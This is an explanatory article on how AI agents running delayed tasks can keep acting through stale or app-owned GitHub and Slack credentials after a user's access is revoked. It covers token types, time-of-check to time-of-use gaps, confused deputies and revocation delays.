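# When a user loses access while their AI agent is still working: revoked permissions and stale credentials

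## How a task can outlast the permission it began with

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software to do things such as read files, change records or send messages. Short tasks end while the person who asked for them is still at the keyboard. Other tasks run for days, pause between steps or start on a schedule, and the person can change teams or leave the company before they finish. The agent may then still have working credentials for services that the person is no longer allowed to use.

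Suppose Dana works on software at a company. On Monday she asks an agent to merge a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that Friday on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and then post about it in a private channel on Slack, the company's messaging service. On Wednesday the company withdraws her access to both services. The agent isn't notified, and on Friday it starts the merge.

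Whether the merge goes through depends on what the agent received on Monday. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to act for a person or an organisation. Dana did this by approving a connection, without sharing her password, and each service then issued the agent a credential, which it can present to prove what it may do. This is usually an access token, which the agent sends with every request and which normally works for a limited time. The service may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent uses to get new access tokens without asking Dana again, so a connection approved on Monday can still work on Friday.

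Some tokens act as Dana and depend on her account, while others belong to an installed application and work independently of it. Both arrangements were common in a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 52% used an application or workload identity, and companies often used several approaches at once.

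When the agent's request arrives on Friday, GitHub has to authenticate the sender, which means establishing who or what it is. GitHub also has to authorize the request, which means deciding whether that sender may merge this pull request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

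The token leaves out most of what Dana meant, which is part of the trouble. A request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal that no service can check mechanically. OAuth, the standard behind many such connections, expresses permissions as broad labels such as "files.read". Surapani and colleagues note that these labels cannot record a task's purpose or make the permission expire when the task is done. The agent's GitHub token might simply permit writing to the repository. Friday and this one pull request appear only in Dana's message to the agent, and the condition that she still belongs on the project isn't written anywhere.

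### What is on record on Friday

The company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts, records the most important fact, which is that Dana's access ended on Wednesday. But it probably has no record of what she asked the agent to do, and the merge request doesn't have to pass through it.

GitHub has the pull request, the token sent with it, and its own list of who may write to the repository, which may not reflect Wednesday's change. Even if it does, Surapani and colleagues observe that a service's own check often covers only the holder of the credential and misses the people and programs behind that holder. Slack keeps a separate list of who belongs to the private channel. If Slack's list is up to date but GitHub's is not, the agent merges the code and then fails to announce it.

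An agent that starts a task on Monday has the user's instruction, its stored tokens and the results of anything it looked up that day. If the user loses access on Wednesday, none of that information will reflect the change unless someone has arranged for the agent to be notified.

One system records that Dana lost her access and another records that an agent is about to act for her, and many companies would struggle to connect the two records. In a survey by Delinea (2026), a company that sells identity security, only 36% of IT leaders could always trace an AI system's access to sensitive data to a named person who had authorised it.

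### Ending the permission, the credential and the agent

When an administrator removes Dana on Wednesday, her permission ends, but the agent's credential may still work and the agent may keep running. The administrator could reasonably think that removing her was enough to stop both.

A stale credential is one that a service still accepts after the permission behind it has ended. Stale credentials create the danger in Dana's case. An access token can also expire while all of Dana's permissions are intact, and the agent then fetches a new one. A token that has stopped working is therefore poor evidence that anyone withdrew Dana's permissions.

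An agent can also stop while its credentials remain active. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a vendor's survey release, reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of those had credentials nobody cleaned up. In other cases, an agent keeps running after its credential is revoked. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes organisations that can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end an agent's session. If the company revoked only the GitHub token, Dana's agent could still post to Slack, perhaps to announce a merge that never happened.

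Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out how little each of the usual signs of a shutdown establishes.

| What the administrator sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirms that it revoked a token | That service no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from the token, cached decisions and work already accepted can still take effect |
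| The agent's process has exited | One process has ended | Remote subtasks, queued messages and timers can still act |
| The agent platform acknowledges a cancellation | The platform accepted the request or tried to carry it out | The underlying work can still finish |

They then construct a case in which someone gets all three signs and is still wrong. Before the shutdown, a queue had accepted a message from the agent, so a remote worker could still act on that message after the token was dead and the process was gone. The case is invented, but ordinary software uses queues like this all the time.

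### Checking on Monday, acting on Friday

Suppose the agent did check on Monday, found that Dana could merge into this repository, and saved the result. If it relies on that result on Friday, it makes a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result.

The error is much older than AI agents. In the textbook example, a privileged Unix program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens it. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the program overwrites the passwords. The attacker has very little time to make the swap, so much of the effort in such attacks goes into slowing the program down.

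When a web service checks a user's rights and acts within the same request, the gap between the check and the action is perhaps milliseconds. The gap is longer for an agent because the language model has to interpret one result before it makes the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software and judged that 56 contained a check that a later action relied on. In a simulated Slack workspace, they measured an average of 1.7 seconds between the check and the action. A task that runs from Monday to Friday can stretch that gap to four days, about 200,000 times as long.

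If changes to a person's access arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of length t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the gap is short. At one change per person per year, the chance for a gap of 1.7 seconds is about 1 in 19 million, so in practice only someone who times the change on purpose would hit it. For a gap of four days, the chance is about 1.1%. A company that runs a thousand four-day tasks should expect the person's access to change midway in around eleven of them, with no attacker involved. The rate is made up, and real changes cluster around reorganisations and departures, but the ratio between the two chances barely depends on the rate.

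Lilienthal and Hong's most effective remedy was to combine the check and the action into a single operation, which cut the gap between them to 0.07 seconds. A check made on Monday can't be combined with a merge on Friday, so the check has to move to Friday. It should happen as close as possible to the commit point, the last moment at which GitHub can still block the merge.

The check also has to cover whether the permission still holds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a software deployment in which someone revokes the only approval but the software, its destination and its specification stay the same. A check for changes to the resource passes, and the deployment succeeds without a live approval. The same could easily happen with Dana's pull request. On Friday the code is the same and the tests still pass, but Dana's standing has changed, and inspecting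 the code won't reveal that.

There is little research on this error in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only two papers on it, one of them Lilienthal and Hong's. Both deal mainly with changes to content the agent is using, such as a file or a web page, rather than changes to a person's rights. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests why existing access control handles Dana's situation badly: it assumes that a person is present, or at least has a valid session, when an action begins. When a scheduled agent starts a run, nobody is there to notice a problem, and the company may have changed its policies since the previous run.

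### Authorization decay

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for the wider problem, in which authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The causes they list include a finished task, a changed instruction and an object that has become more sensitive since the agent gained access to it.

A token's expiry time only partly prevents a task from outlasting its permission. The token can remain valid for hours after the task is complete. It can also expire halfway through, forcing the agent to get new authorization without anyone reviewing what the authority was for. The issuer sets the expiry time when it creates the token, so an unexpired token reflects the situation at that time and is weak evidence that the task is still authorized.

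Surapani and colleagues say systems should track, in addition to the token's lifetime, how long the task lasts, when it was approved, when policy was last checked, how many actions the agent has taken, and whether anyone has revoked anything. They also warn against asking for reapproval too often, because people get tired of it and grant a broad "remember my approval", which brings the old problem back in a worse form.

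"Decay" is a slightly misleading word for what happened to Dana, because it suggests a gradual loss, and her right ended at a particular moment on Wednesday, which the company has on record. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, from task completion to leaked credentials and detected attacks, but they omit the case of a person who loses her own access. Their argument is also conceptual, and they do not measure how often decay occurs.

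Some evidence suggests that the problem exists in real products. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies a closely related problem, "residual authority", in which a user's consent outlives the context that justified it. The study covers eight production agents and confirms on three agent systems that legitimately acquired authority can remain exploitable after the context changes. Matching each new action more finely against the original consent reduced the exposure but did not remove it, because time still passed between the consent and the action.

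### What "lost her access" can mean

Wednesday's change can take several forms, and a check that catches one of them can miss another.

- The company deactivates Dana's account. Whatever depends on the account ought to end in every service, which leaves the question of what the agent holds that does not depend on it.
- Someone removes her from one GitHub organisation or one Slack channel. Her account still works, so a check that the account is active finds nothing wrong. Half of Friday's task may even be legitimate.
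- An administrator demotes her from write access to read access. The agent can still open the pull request, and a successful read is no evidence that it may merge.
- Dana withdraws her consent. She keeps every right she had on Monday but no longer wants the agent to act for her. A lookup of her permissions passes, because only the delegation has ended.
- The company restores her access on Thursday. A check on Friday passes too, and somebody has to decide whether Monday's instruction survived the interruption.

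### How common lingering access is

Delinea surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders, and separately 2,250 other employees, at organisations with at least 500 staff in eight countries. Help Net Security reported that 42% of the leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI system's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule or leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, a French account of the same survey, adds that in half of cases the company lets the agent act with the rights of the person who launched it.

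It is less clear how many organisations check an agent's access while it works. About 51% of those in Delinea's survey compare AI access with policy in real time, while only 34% in Cequence Security's survey evaluate an agent's authorization when it attempts a specific action. The Cequence survey had just 202 respondents, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), and the questions differ enough that wording alone might explain the gap.

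Over 12 weeks, Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems, and Help Net Security reported the results in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. About 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Some of these may be working as intended, since some agents run only once a quarter, but that is harder to argue for the 44% that had not run in 180 days. Among all the agents examined, 19% used keys or tokens that never expire. Someone outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without verifying who sent the request.

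Delinea and Arrakis are security vendors with a commercial interest in large numbers, and Arrakis looked only at its own customers. More importantly for Dana, neither figure measures actions taken after a revocation. The 42% refers to what happens when a session ends, and a company could handle that badly while still revoking departing employees' access well. The 76% refers to agents that did nothing. A separate Delinea survey (2026) of 1,000 senior finance leaders is closer to her case. In it, "a sizable share" of the organisations using AI reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left, though Delinea's announcement gives no percentage.

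## Whose access the agent uses in GitHub and Slack

Whether Dana's agent can still act on Friday depends first on the kind of credential it received on Monday. GitHub and Slack each issue user tokens, tied to her account, and app tokens, tied to an installed application. An agent could easily hold a user token for one service and an app token for the other.

When the administrator removes Dana on Wednesday, an agent using her user token should lose its access too. An agent using an app token probably keeps all of its access, because the company didn't revoke any of the app's permissions.

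### Slack tokens

According to Slack's *Tokens*, a user token gives an app the same access as one member of the workspace, including the same channels and conversations. Anything the agent posts with Dana's user token appears to come from her.

A bot token represents a bot user, an account that belongs to the app and has its own channel memberships. Slack recommends bot tokens for most purposes, because an app that acts independently can stay installed after the company deactivates the person who installed it.

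A workflow token is a bot token for one step of an automated workflow. It expires after 15 minutes, or sooner if the step finishes or fails, and the app cannot refresh it. Friday's run would need a new token because Monday's would have expired.

If the company deactivates Dana's Slack account, Slack revokes her tokens, and an agent that relies on her user token can't post on Friday. Slack can notify the app with a revocation event, but an agent that misses the event receives only an error message. Slack's *auth.revoke method*, a reference page for developers, defines the error "token_revoked" to cover a deleted user, a deleted workspace and a removed app, so the agent can't tell from the error that Dana has left.

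Bot users keep working after the deactivation, and so do incoming webhooks, which are web addresses that let a program post messages into Slack. Internal apps, which a company builds for its own use, are a partial exception because Slack deactivates an internal app if the company has deactivated every collaborator on it. Dana's agent therefore stops on Wednesday if she was its only collaborator, but keeps running if she had added a colleague who still works there.

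### When Dana leaves only the private channel

The company might instead remove Dana from the private channel and leave her Slack account alone. Her user token gives the agent only the access she has, so the agent should lose access to the channel when she does.

Slack's token documentation doesn't describe what happens with a bot token in this case, but the agent can almost certainly still post on Friday, because the token belongs to the app and the bot is still in the channel. An error message for a discontinued type of token supports this. Slack tells developers who receive it to make sure the app is a member of the conversation, and doesn't mention the person who asked for the post. A team could confirm that the agent can still post in a few minutes with a test channel.

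Reading the channel raises the same problem. Dana still has a Slack account, so she could ask the agent in a direct message to summarise the channel she has just left. If the bot has permission to read the channel's messages, it could send her the summary.

With workflow tokens, access depends more on the person who started the workflow. A workflow can sometimes see a private channel that its bot hasn't joined, which Slack calls "borrowed visibility". The person who started the workflow must be in the channel, and the channel must be either the one where the workflow began or one that someone selected in the workflow's form. Once Dana has left the channel, a workflow she starts can't borrow her visibility. But if the bot is a member, the workflow can see the channel whether or not Dana can.

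An administrator could stop the bot by revoking its token. This deactivates the bot user and removes it from its channels, so the bot would also stop working for everyone else.

### GitHub credentials that act as Dana

Some companies let staff use their own GitHub accounts. If Dana's company does this, it can remove her from its organisation (the shared space that contains its repositories), but her account still exists. Other companies use Enterprise Managed Users, which are accounts the company controls.

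GitHub's *Removing a member from your organization* describes how removal affects forks (personal copies of a repository), invitations and billing, but doesn't mention tokens, keys or apps. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* doesn't list leaving an organisation among the reasons a token stops working. Dana's tokens therefore probably still identify her to GitHub on Friday, but they no longer give access to the organisation's private repositories.

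**GitHub App user access tokens.** A GitHub App is an application that a company installs on chosen repositories. It can obtain a user access token for each person who authorizes it, and GitHub limits that token to permissions that the app and the person both have:

effective permissions = the app's permissions ∩ Dana's permissions

If the app can reach repositories A and B, and Dana can reach B and C, the token reaches only B. If the app may write to B but Dana may only read it, the token can only read B.

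Dana's permissions change on Wednesday, so it matters when GitHub calculates this overlap. If GitHub did so only when issuing a token, one issued on Wednesday morning could keep her old rights into the afternoon. GitHub's documentation suggests that it recalculates the overlap for every request, though it doesn't say so explicitly. The field that normally lists a token's permissions is always empty for these tokens, so the app doesn't receive a fixed list. GitHub also says that an OAuth app's token, which comes from the same authorization process, loses access when the user does, for instance when the user loses write access to a repository. A company can test this by demoting a spare account and then trying to write with a token issued before the demotion.

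Monday's user access token lasts eight hours by default, but the refresh token issued with it lasts six months. On Friday the agent can probably still get a new access token, because GitHub doesn't list removal from an organisation as a reason for the refresh to fail. The agent should still be unable to merge using the new token, because Dana can't merge. So a successful refresh doesn't show that the agent still has the right to act. The owner of a GitHub App can also turn off the eight-hour expiry, though GitHub advises against it.

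**OAuth app tokens.** An OAuth app can act only on behalf of a user. Its token lasts until someone revokes it or it goes unused for a year. The token loses access to a repository when Dana does, but GitHub doesn't require the app to tell anyone, so the company may find out only when the merge fails on Friday. GitHub records an action taken with a GitHub App's user token as the app acting for Dana, while an action taken through an OAuth app looks like Dana's own.

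Dana creates a **personal access token** herself and gives it to the agent in place of a password. A classic token covers every repository she can access in her organisations and needs no expiry date. A fine-grained token can cover selected repositories and lasts up to a year, or indefinitely if the company allows it. GitHub removes either kind after a year without use.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* says both kinds of token become "inactive if the user loses access to the resource". This probably means inactive for that resource, since the same token may also cover Dana's own projects. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* seems to conflict with this, because it says classic tokens can reach an organisation's resources until they expire unless the organisation restricts them. That statement comes from a passage on which tokens an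 owner can review, and it most likely assumes the user still has access. A company that depends on classic tokens going inactive when a user loses access should test whether they do.

**User SSH keys.** An SSH key is a cryptographic key that lets a program download and upload code without a password. A user's key belongs to their account and lasts until someone deletes it or it goes unused for a year. GitHub's credential reference doesn't describe what happens to the key when the user is removed from an organisation. Presumably it stops working for the repositories Dana can no longer access, because it gives no access beyond hers.

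For all four kinds, losing access to one repository should have the same effect as losing access to the organisation, but only for that repository. GitHub's *About access to organization repositories* says that a collaborator removed from a repository loses read and write access to it.

Removing someone from a GitHub organisation can also take away less access than an administrator expects. If the company has several organisations under one enterprise account and Dana still belongs to another of them, she keeps access to the first organisation's "internal" repositories, which are open across the enterprise. An agent with her token would presumably keep that access too. GitHub also saves a removed member's details for three months so that the organisation can reinstate her. If the company reinstated Dana on Thursday, her old tokens would probably work again on Friday.

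### GitHub credentials that do not depend on Dana

A GitHub App can also act as itself, with an installation token. The token lasts one hour, but the app can use its private key to request another whenever it needs one. GitHub says that the app continues to work after the person who installed it leaves the organisation. An installation token loses access to a repository when an administrator removes that repository from the installation, but not when Dana is removed from the repository. The signed format that GitHub (2026) began to introduce in April includes details of the app and its installation, but GitHub doesn't mention a requester among them.

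The company can end the app's access by uninstalling it, which GitHub says deactivates all its installation tokens. Uninstalling the app also ends its work for every other employee.

A deploy key is an SSH key attached to one repository instead of a person. It has no expiry date, and GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that it stays active after its creator loses access to the repository. Deploy keys are read-only unless someone gives them write access. An agent with a writable key could merge the code itself and push the result, if the repository's rules allow direct pushes.

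Whether a deploy key disappears along with Dana's other credentials depends on how she created it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* gives these rules:

- If she used a personal access token, deleting that token deletes the key.
- If she used an OAuth app's token, revoking that token deletes the key.
- If she used a GitHub App's user access token, revoking the token leaves the key in place.
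- If the app created the key with its own installation token, even uninstalling the app leaves the key in place.

An agent with administrative permission could therefore use a token that lasts eight hours to create a deploy key that never expires. GitHub turned deploy keys off by default for new organisations but left them on for existing ones (*Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]*, 2024).

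Two other arrangements separate the agent's access from Dana's. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN for each job and ends it when the job finishes, though a separate rule governs whether a scheduled workflow still starts after someone leaves. A company can also create a machine user, an ordinary GitHub account reserved for automation. The agent then has a user token, but it belongs to the machine account, so removing Dana doesn't affect it.

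### Losing single sign-on authorization

Single sign-on lets staff log in to many services through the company's identity provider. On GitHub Enterprise Cloud, a company can require a further authorization before a person's token or key can reach the organisation's resources. An administrator can withdraw this authorization without revoking the credential or removing Dana from the organisation. The requirement doesn't apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves.

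A classic personal access token or user SSH key then stops working for that organisation, and Dana can't authorize the same one again. A fine-grained token loses its link to the organisation, but GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* says that the user can restore the link, sometimes subject to approval. Dana may therefore be able to regain access with the same fine-grained token if Dana is still a member.

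GitHub automatically authorizes OAuth app tokens and GitHub App user access tokens when a person approves the app during an active single sign-on session. Administrators can't see these authorizations or directly withdraw one from an individual token, but they can withdraw all of Dana's authorizations at once.

Losing authorization does not affect installation tokens, GITHUB_TOKEN or deploy keys. With managed accounts, the company can also delete every token and key that belongs to Dana, but GitHub says installation tokens keep working even then. So even after an administrator takes the strongest action GitHub offers against Dana's credentials, an agent with an installation token could still merge on Friday.

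GitHub describes all of these as steps an administrator takes. It doesn't list a disabled account at the identity provider as a reason for a token to stop working, so disabling Dana there on Wednesday may not be enough.

### The credentials compared

"Inferred" marks an outcome that the documentation doesn't state but that follows from its description of the credential. "SSO" stands for single sign-on.

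| Credential | Whose identity | Lifetime | Effect of deactivating Dana in Slack or removing her from the GitHub organisation | Effect of a narrower loss of rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack user token | Dana | No default lifetime stated; the app can turn on rotation | Slack revokes it | Loses the private channel when she does (inferred) |
| Slack bot token | The app's bot | No default lifetime stated; the app can turn on rotation | Keeps working, unless an internal app has no active collaborators left | Keeps the channel while the bot is a member (inferred) |
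| Slack workflow token | The app's bot, which may borrow the view of the person who started the workflow | At most 15 minutes | Not stated | Can't borrow her view of a channel she has left; keeps a channel the bot has joined |
| GitHub App user access token | Dana, acting through the app | 8 hours by default, with a 6-month refresh token | Loses the private repositories that she loses (inferred) | Loses the same repository or write access (timing inferred); loses protected resources if an administrator withdraws SSO authorization |
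| OAuth app token | Dana | Until someone revokes it, or a year without use | Loses the resources that she loses | Loses the same repository or write access; loses protected resources if an administrator withdraws SSO authorization |
| Personal access token | Dana | Classic: no required expiry. Fine-grained: up to a year, or no expiry. GitHub removes both after a year without use | Inactive for the resources that she loses | Inactive for the same repository; an administrator can withdraw SSO authorization, though she may be able to relink a fine-grained token |
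| User SSH key | Dana | Until someone deletes it, or a year without use | Loses the repositories that she loses (inferred) | Loses the same repository (inferred); an administrator can withdraw SSO authorization |
| GitHub App installation token | The app | 1 hour; the app can request more | Keeps working | Keeps working; needs no SSO authorization |
| Deploy key | The repository | No expiry | Keeps working | Keeps working; needs no SSO authorization |
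| GITHUB_TOKEN | A workflow run | Until the job ends | Not stated for a job already running | Not stated for loss of a repository; loss of SSO authorization has no effect |

A token's lifetime is a poor guide to whether it will still work on the repository after Dana loses access on Friday. An OAuth app's token can last for years, but it loses access to the repository when she does. Her removal has no effect on an installation token, which lasts an hour.

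### The app as a confused deputy

Suppose the agent uses app tokens for both services. On Friday it requests a new installation token from GitHub. GitHub confirms that the app may write to the repository and merges the pull request. Slack confirms that the bot may post in the private channel and publishes the message.

The app used its authority to do both of these things for Dana, who could no longer do either herself. None of these credentials is stale, because the company never withdrew the app's permissions. The installation token may be only seconds old, so shortening its lifetime to a minute wouldn't help.

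A program in this position is called a confused deputy because it ends up misusing its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norman Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the user didn't, and it destroyed the billing records.

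Like Hardy's user, Dana supplies a name, in her case that of a pull request, and the app supplies the authority to merge it. But Hardy's user never had the right to change the billing file, so a check when the request arrived would have prevented the damage. Dana would have passed that check, because she had the right to merge on Monday. She also needn't be trying to trick anyone, since she may have forgotten about the task.

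This difference limits how much capabilities, the standard remedy for confused deputies, can help. A capability is an object that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file, the user couldn't have supplied one for the billing file. Dana, however, could have supplied a valid capability on Monday, and it would still work on Friday unless the company could cancel it on Wednesday.

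The merge would also be hard to trace to Dana. An installation token identifies the app's bot, so GitHub records the bot as the actor. An investigator would need the app's own records to learn that the request came from her.

### Checking the requester before using the app's authority

The app can avoid becoming a confused deputy by checking what Dana may do now before it uses its own permissions. For her task, this would work as follows:

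1. On Monday, the app stores Dana's GitHub and Slack account identifiers with the task, along with the repository, the pull request and the channel.
2. On Friday, before it merges, the app checks whether Dana's GitHub account can still write to that repository. Before it posts, it checks whether her Slack account is still in the private channel.
3. If the answer to either check is no, or the service doesn't respond, the app refuses that action and asks someone who currently has the right to decide.

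The permission check has to cover the specific action the agent will take. GitHub lets an app look up which repositories a person's user access token can access, but some of these may be repositories the person can read and not merge into.

The app can often leave the comparison to GitHub by merging with Dana's user access token instead of its own installation token. GitHub then allows only what both Dana and the app are permitted to do. If Dana keeps her rights but withdraws her consent, GitHub rejects her token with a "401 Bad Credentials" error. With an installation token, GitHub would still accept the merge, so the app would have to stop by itself when GitHub notifies it that she has withdrawn authorization.

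A developer can accidentally undo this protection by having the app retry with its installation token when a merge fails with Dana's token. The retry will often work, but if the first attempt failed because Dana lost her access, the app will have completed a merge she is no longer allowed to make.

Another weakness of requiring both sets of permissions is that an app serving a whole company needs enough access for everyone who might use it, and it has that access all the time. The app can narrow each GitHub token to particular repositories and permissions, which limits the damage if the token leaks or the agent makes a mistake. Narrowing the token doesn't fix Dana's case, because a token limited to this one repository can still merge her pull request.

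Checking the requester's access is up to the app's developer, because GitHub and Slack can't compare an app token with the rights of a requester they don't know about. A company that buys an agent should ask the vendor whose permissions the agent checks when a delayed task runs. It should test the answer by requesting a task from a spare account, then removing that account before the agent acts.

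### Why companies use app tokens anyway

App tokens let an agent's jobs continue after the employee who set them up has left. A company may need this if it relies on the agent to merge routine updates or post release notices. GitHub therefore recommends GitHub Apps for long-lived integrations, and warns that automation built on a personal access token could break when the user loses access. Slack prefers bot tokens for the same reason.

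GitHub App tokens can also expose less. An OAuth app can generally reach everything its user can, within broad categories of permission, and the category it needs for pull requests also includes the repository's code. A GitHub App can be limited to pull requests in one repository. If Dana has access to hundreds of repositories, giving the agent her classic personal access token to merge one pull request would be much riskier than installing a narrow app.

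A company therefore shouldn't replace every app token with a user token. A GitHub App's user access token suits a personal request like Dana's fairly well, because it allows only what both the app's narrow permissions and her own permit. An installation token suits work the company itself has approved, as long as a current employee is responsible for it.

If Friday's merge is part of a planned release, a colleague who can still merge may take over the task after Dana's removal, and the app should then check the colleague's permissions on Friday. If nobody takes it over, the request is still Dana's, and the app should not carry it out just because the app still has access to the repository.

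## How long a revoked permission keeps working

An agent that uses Dana's own permissions should stop working once the company withdraws them, but may not stop immediately. The revocation delay is the time between when a permission is withdrawn and the last action that can still succeed under it. It can last from seconds to months, depending on how the services share information about her.

### From the identity provider to the refused request

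Suppose an administrator disables Dana's account at the company's identity provider at noon on Wednesday. Several things have to happen before GitHub or Slack refuses her agent's requests, and each can add a delay:

1. The identity provider, or a person, informs the issuer of the agent's token. GitHub and Slack issue their own tokens, so the change has to pass from one company's systems to another's. It may wait for a scheduled synchronisation, or for an administrator to remove Dana by hand.
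2. The issuer records the revocation on all its servers. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, note that some servers may know about a revocation before others do.
3. The service that handles the request stops relying on older information, such as an unexpired token, a saved answer from the issuer or an old copy of the permission list.
4. Requests that had already passed their last check either finish or fail.

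The first step may never happen, since disabling Dana at the identity provider may not affect her GitHub tokens.

### Reading a token or asking its issuer

A service can validate some tokens without contacting another system. These self-contained tokens contain the user's identity, permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service checks the signature and expiry time, then decides whether to allow the request. The signature proves that the issuer created the token and that nobody has altered it, but not that the user still has the permissions the token lists. A token signed at 11:55 on Wednesday still passes these checks at 12:30, after Dana's removal.

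Other tokens are handles, strings that point to a record the issuer keeps, so the service has to look them up with the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. The service sends the token to the issuer, which returns whether it is "active" and can add details such as the user's name and permissions. A service can also use introspection with self-contained tokens if it needs more recent information than they include.

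An "active" reply generally means the issuer created this token, the person who authorised it hasn't revoked it, and it hasn't expired. Richer requires the issuer to check for revocation if its tokens can be revoked, but otherwise lets the issuer decide what "active" covers. An issuer that hasn't been notified of Dana's removal can therefore reply "active" and still comply with the standard. An inactive reply shouldn't include a reason, so the service can't tell whether Dana lost her access or the token expired.

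Asking the issuer about every request adds network traffic, so the standard allows the service to save and reuse a reply. If the issuer revokes the token one second after replying, the service keeps accepting the token until the saved reply expires. Richer forbids services from keeping a reply beyond the token's stated expiry time, and suggests that highly sensitive systems can choose not to save replies.

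### A bound on the delay

If W is the revocation delay, then:

W ≤ d + h + e

- d is the time until the issuer learns of the change.
- h is how long the service can keep relying on information from before the issuer learned of it. If the service reads tokens locally, h is the remaining life of the agent's token. If it asks the issuer, h is the greatest age at which it will still use a saved reply.
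- e is the time from the last check to the action's effect.

The bound comes from the worst case, with time measured from when the company withdraws Dana's permission. Until time d, the issuer can still give the agent a new token or confirm that an old one is active. If it does so just before d, the service can rely on that token or confirmation for another h. The last request can therefore pass a check as late as d + h and take effect up to e after that.

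The following numbers are illustrative, in minutes:

| How the service validates tokens | d | h | e | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads tokens locally; tokens last an hour | 10 | 60 | 5 | 75 |
| Reads tokens locally; tokens last five minutes | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Asks the issuer; saves replies for a minute | 10 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Asks the issuer every time | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The delay reaches 75 minutes only if the agent renews its token just before the issuer learns of the change. If the token's age at that moment is random, the token has 30 minutes left on average, and the delay averages about 45 minutes.

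Once the service asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid, most of the delay comes from d, the time it takes to inform the issuer of the revocation. A company with a 16-minute bound would shorten it by only one minute if the service stopped saving the issuer's replies, but by nine if the company informed the issuer within one minute instead of ten.

If Dana loses her permission at noon on Wednesday, even the 75-minute bound ends at 13:15. The agent doesn't try to merge until Friday, so all four arrangements should prevent it. If the merge succeeds anyway, one of the assumptions behind the bound must be wrong. Perhaps the change never reached the issuer, or it did and the issuer kept renewing the agent's token.

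Revocation can also take much longer than expected to take effect. A request might wait in a queue for days after its last check, and a session that is already open may not be checked again until it closes. When several people are editing an Office document together, a policy change may not remove someone's access until they close the document or the app, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, part of the documentation for its identity service Entra.

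### What OAuth revocation requires

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed OAuth's revocation standard mainly for applications that no longer need their tokens, for example because a user has logged out or uninstalled them. The application sends its token to the issuer, which checks that it issued the token to that application before revoking it. Dana's company can't use this to revoke a token belonging to somebody else's agent. The company needs the agent's operator to send the request, or a separate control that the issuer provides for administrators.

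The standard treats the two kinds of token differently:

- An issuer must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended.
- When an application revokes a refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens from the same authorization, if it supports revoking them.
- When an application revokes an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token in place.

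An agent giving up its access should revoke the refresh token. If it revokes only the access token, it may still be able to get another one.

The issuer's reply is also easy to misread. A success code can mean either that the issuer revoked the token or that the token was already invalid. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the application has to assume that the token still exists.

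An administrator can disable an account and revoke its sessions in Microsoft Entra ID, but without the newer protections described below, this affects only refresh tokens. An access token that someone already holds can then keep working for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an identity provider to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. The issuer would have to revoke every active refresh token and make the user sign in again before issuing new tokens. Revoking access tokens would again be optional, because an issuer may have no practical way to withdraw self-contained ones. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document, and the February version was due to expire in August 2026.

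A success reply under this proposal means only that revocation has begun. The issuer can send another message when revocation is complete, but doesn't have to. An administrator who gets a success reply at 12:01 on Wednesday shouldn't yet assume that Dana's agent has lost access.

### Renewing a token after a long sleep

If Dana's agent is paused from Monday to Friday, its one-hour access token expires on Monday, but the agent can use its refresh token to request a new access token when it resumes. The issuer grants the request if it checks only that the refresh token is genuine and unrevoked.

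Shortening access tokens from an hour to five minutes wouldn't change this, because the agent would get a new five-minute token on Friday and could renew it as often as necessary. The outcome depends on whether the issuer checks Dana's current status when it renews the token. Microsoft says Entra may refuse a renewal because the user is disabled in the company's directory.

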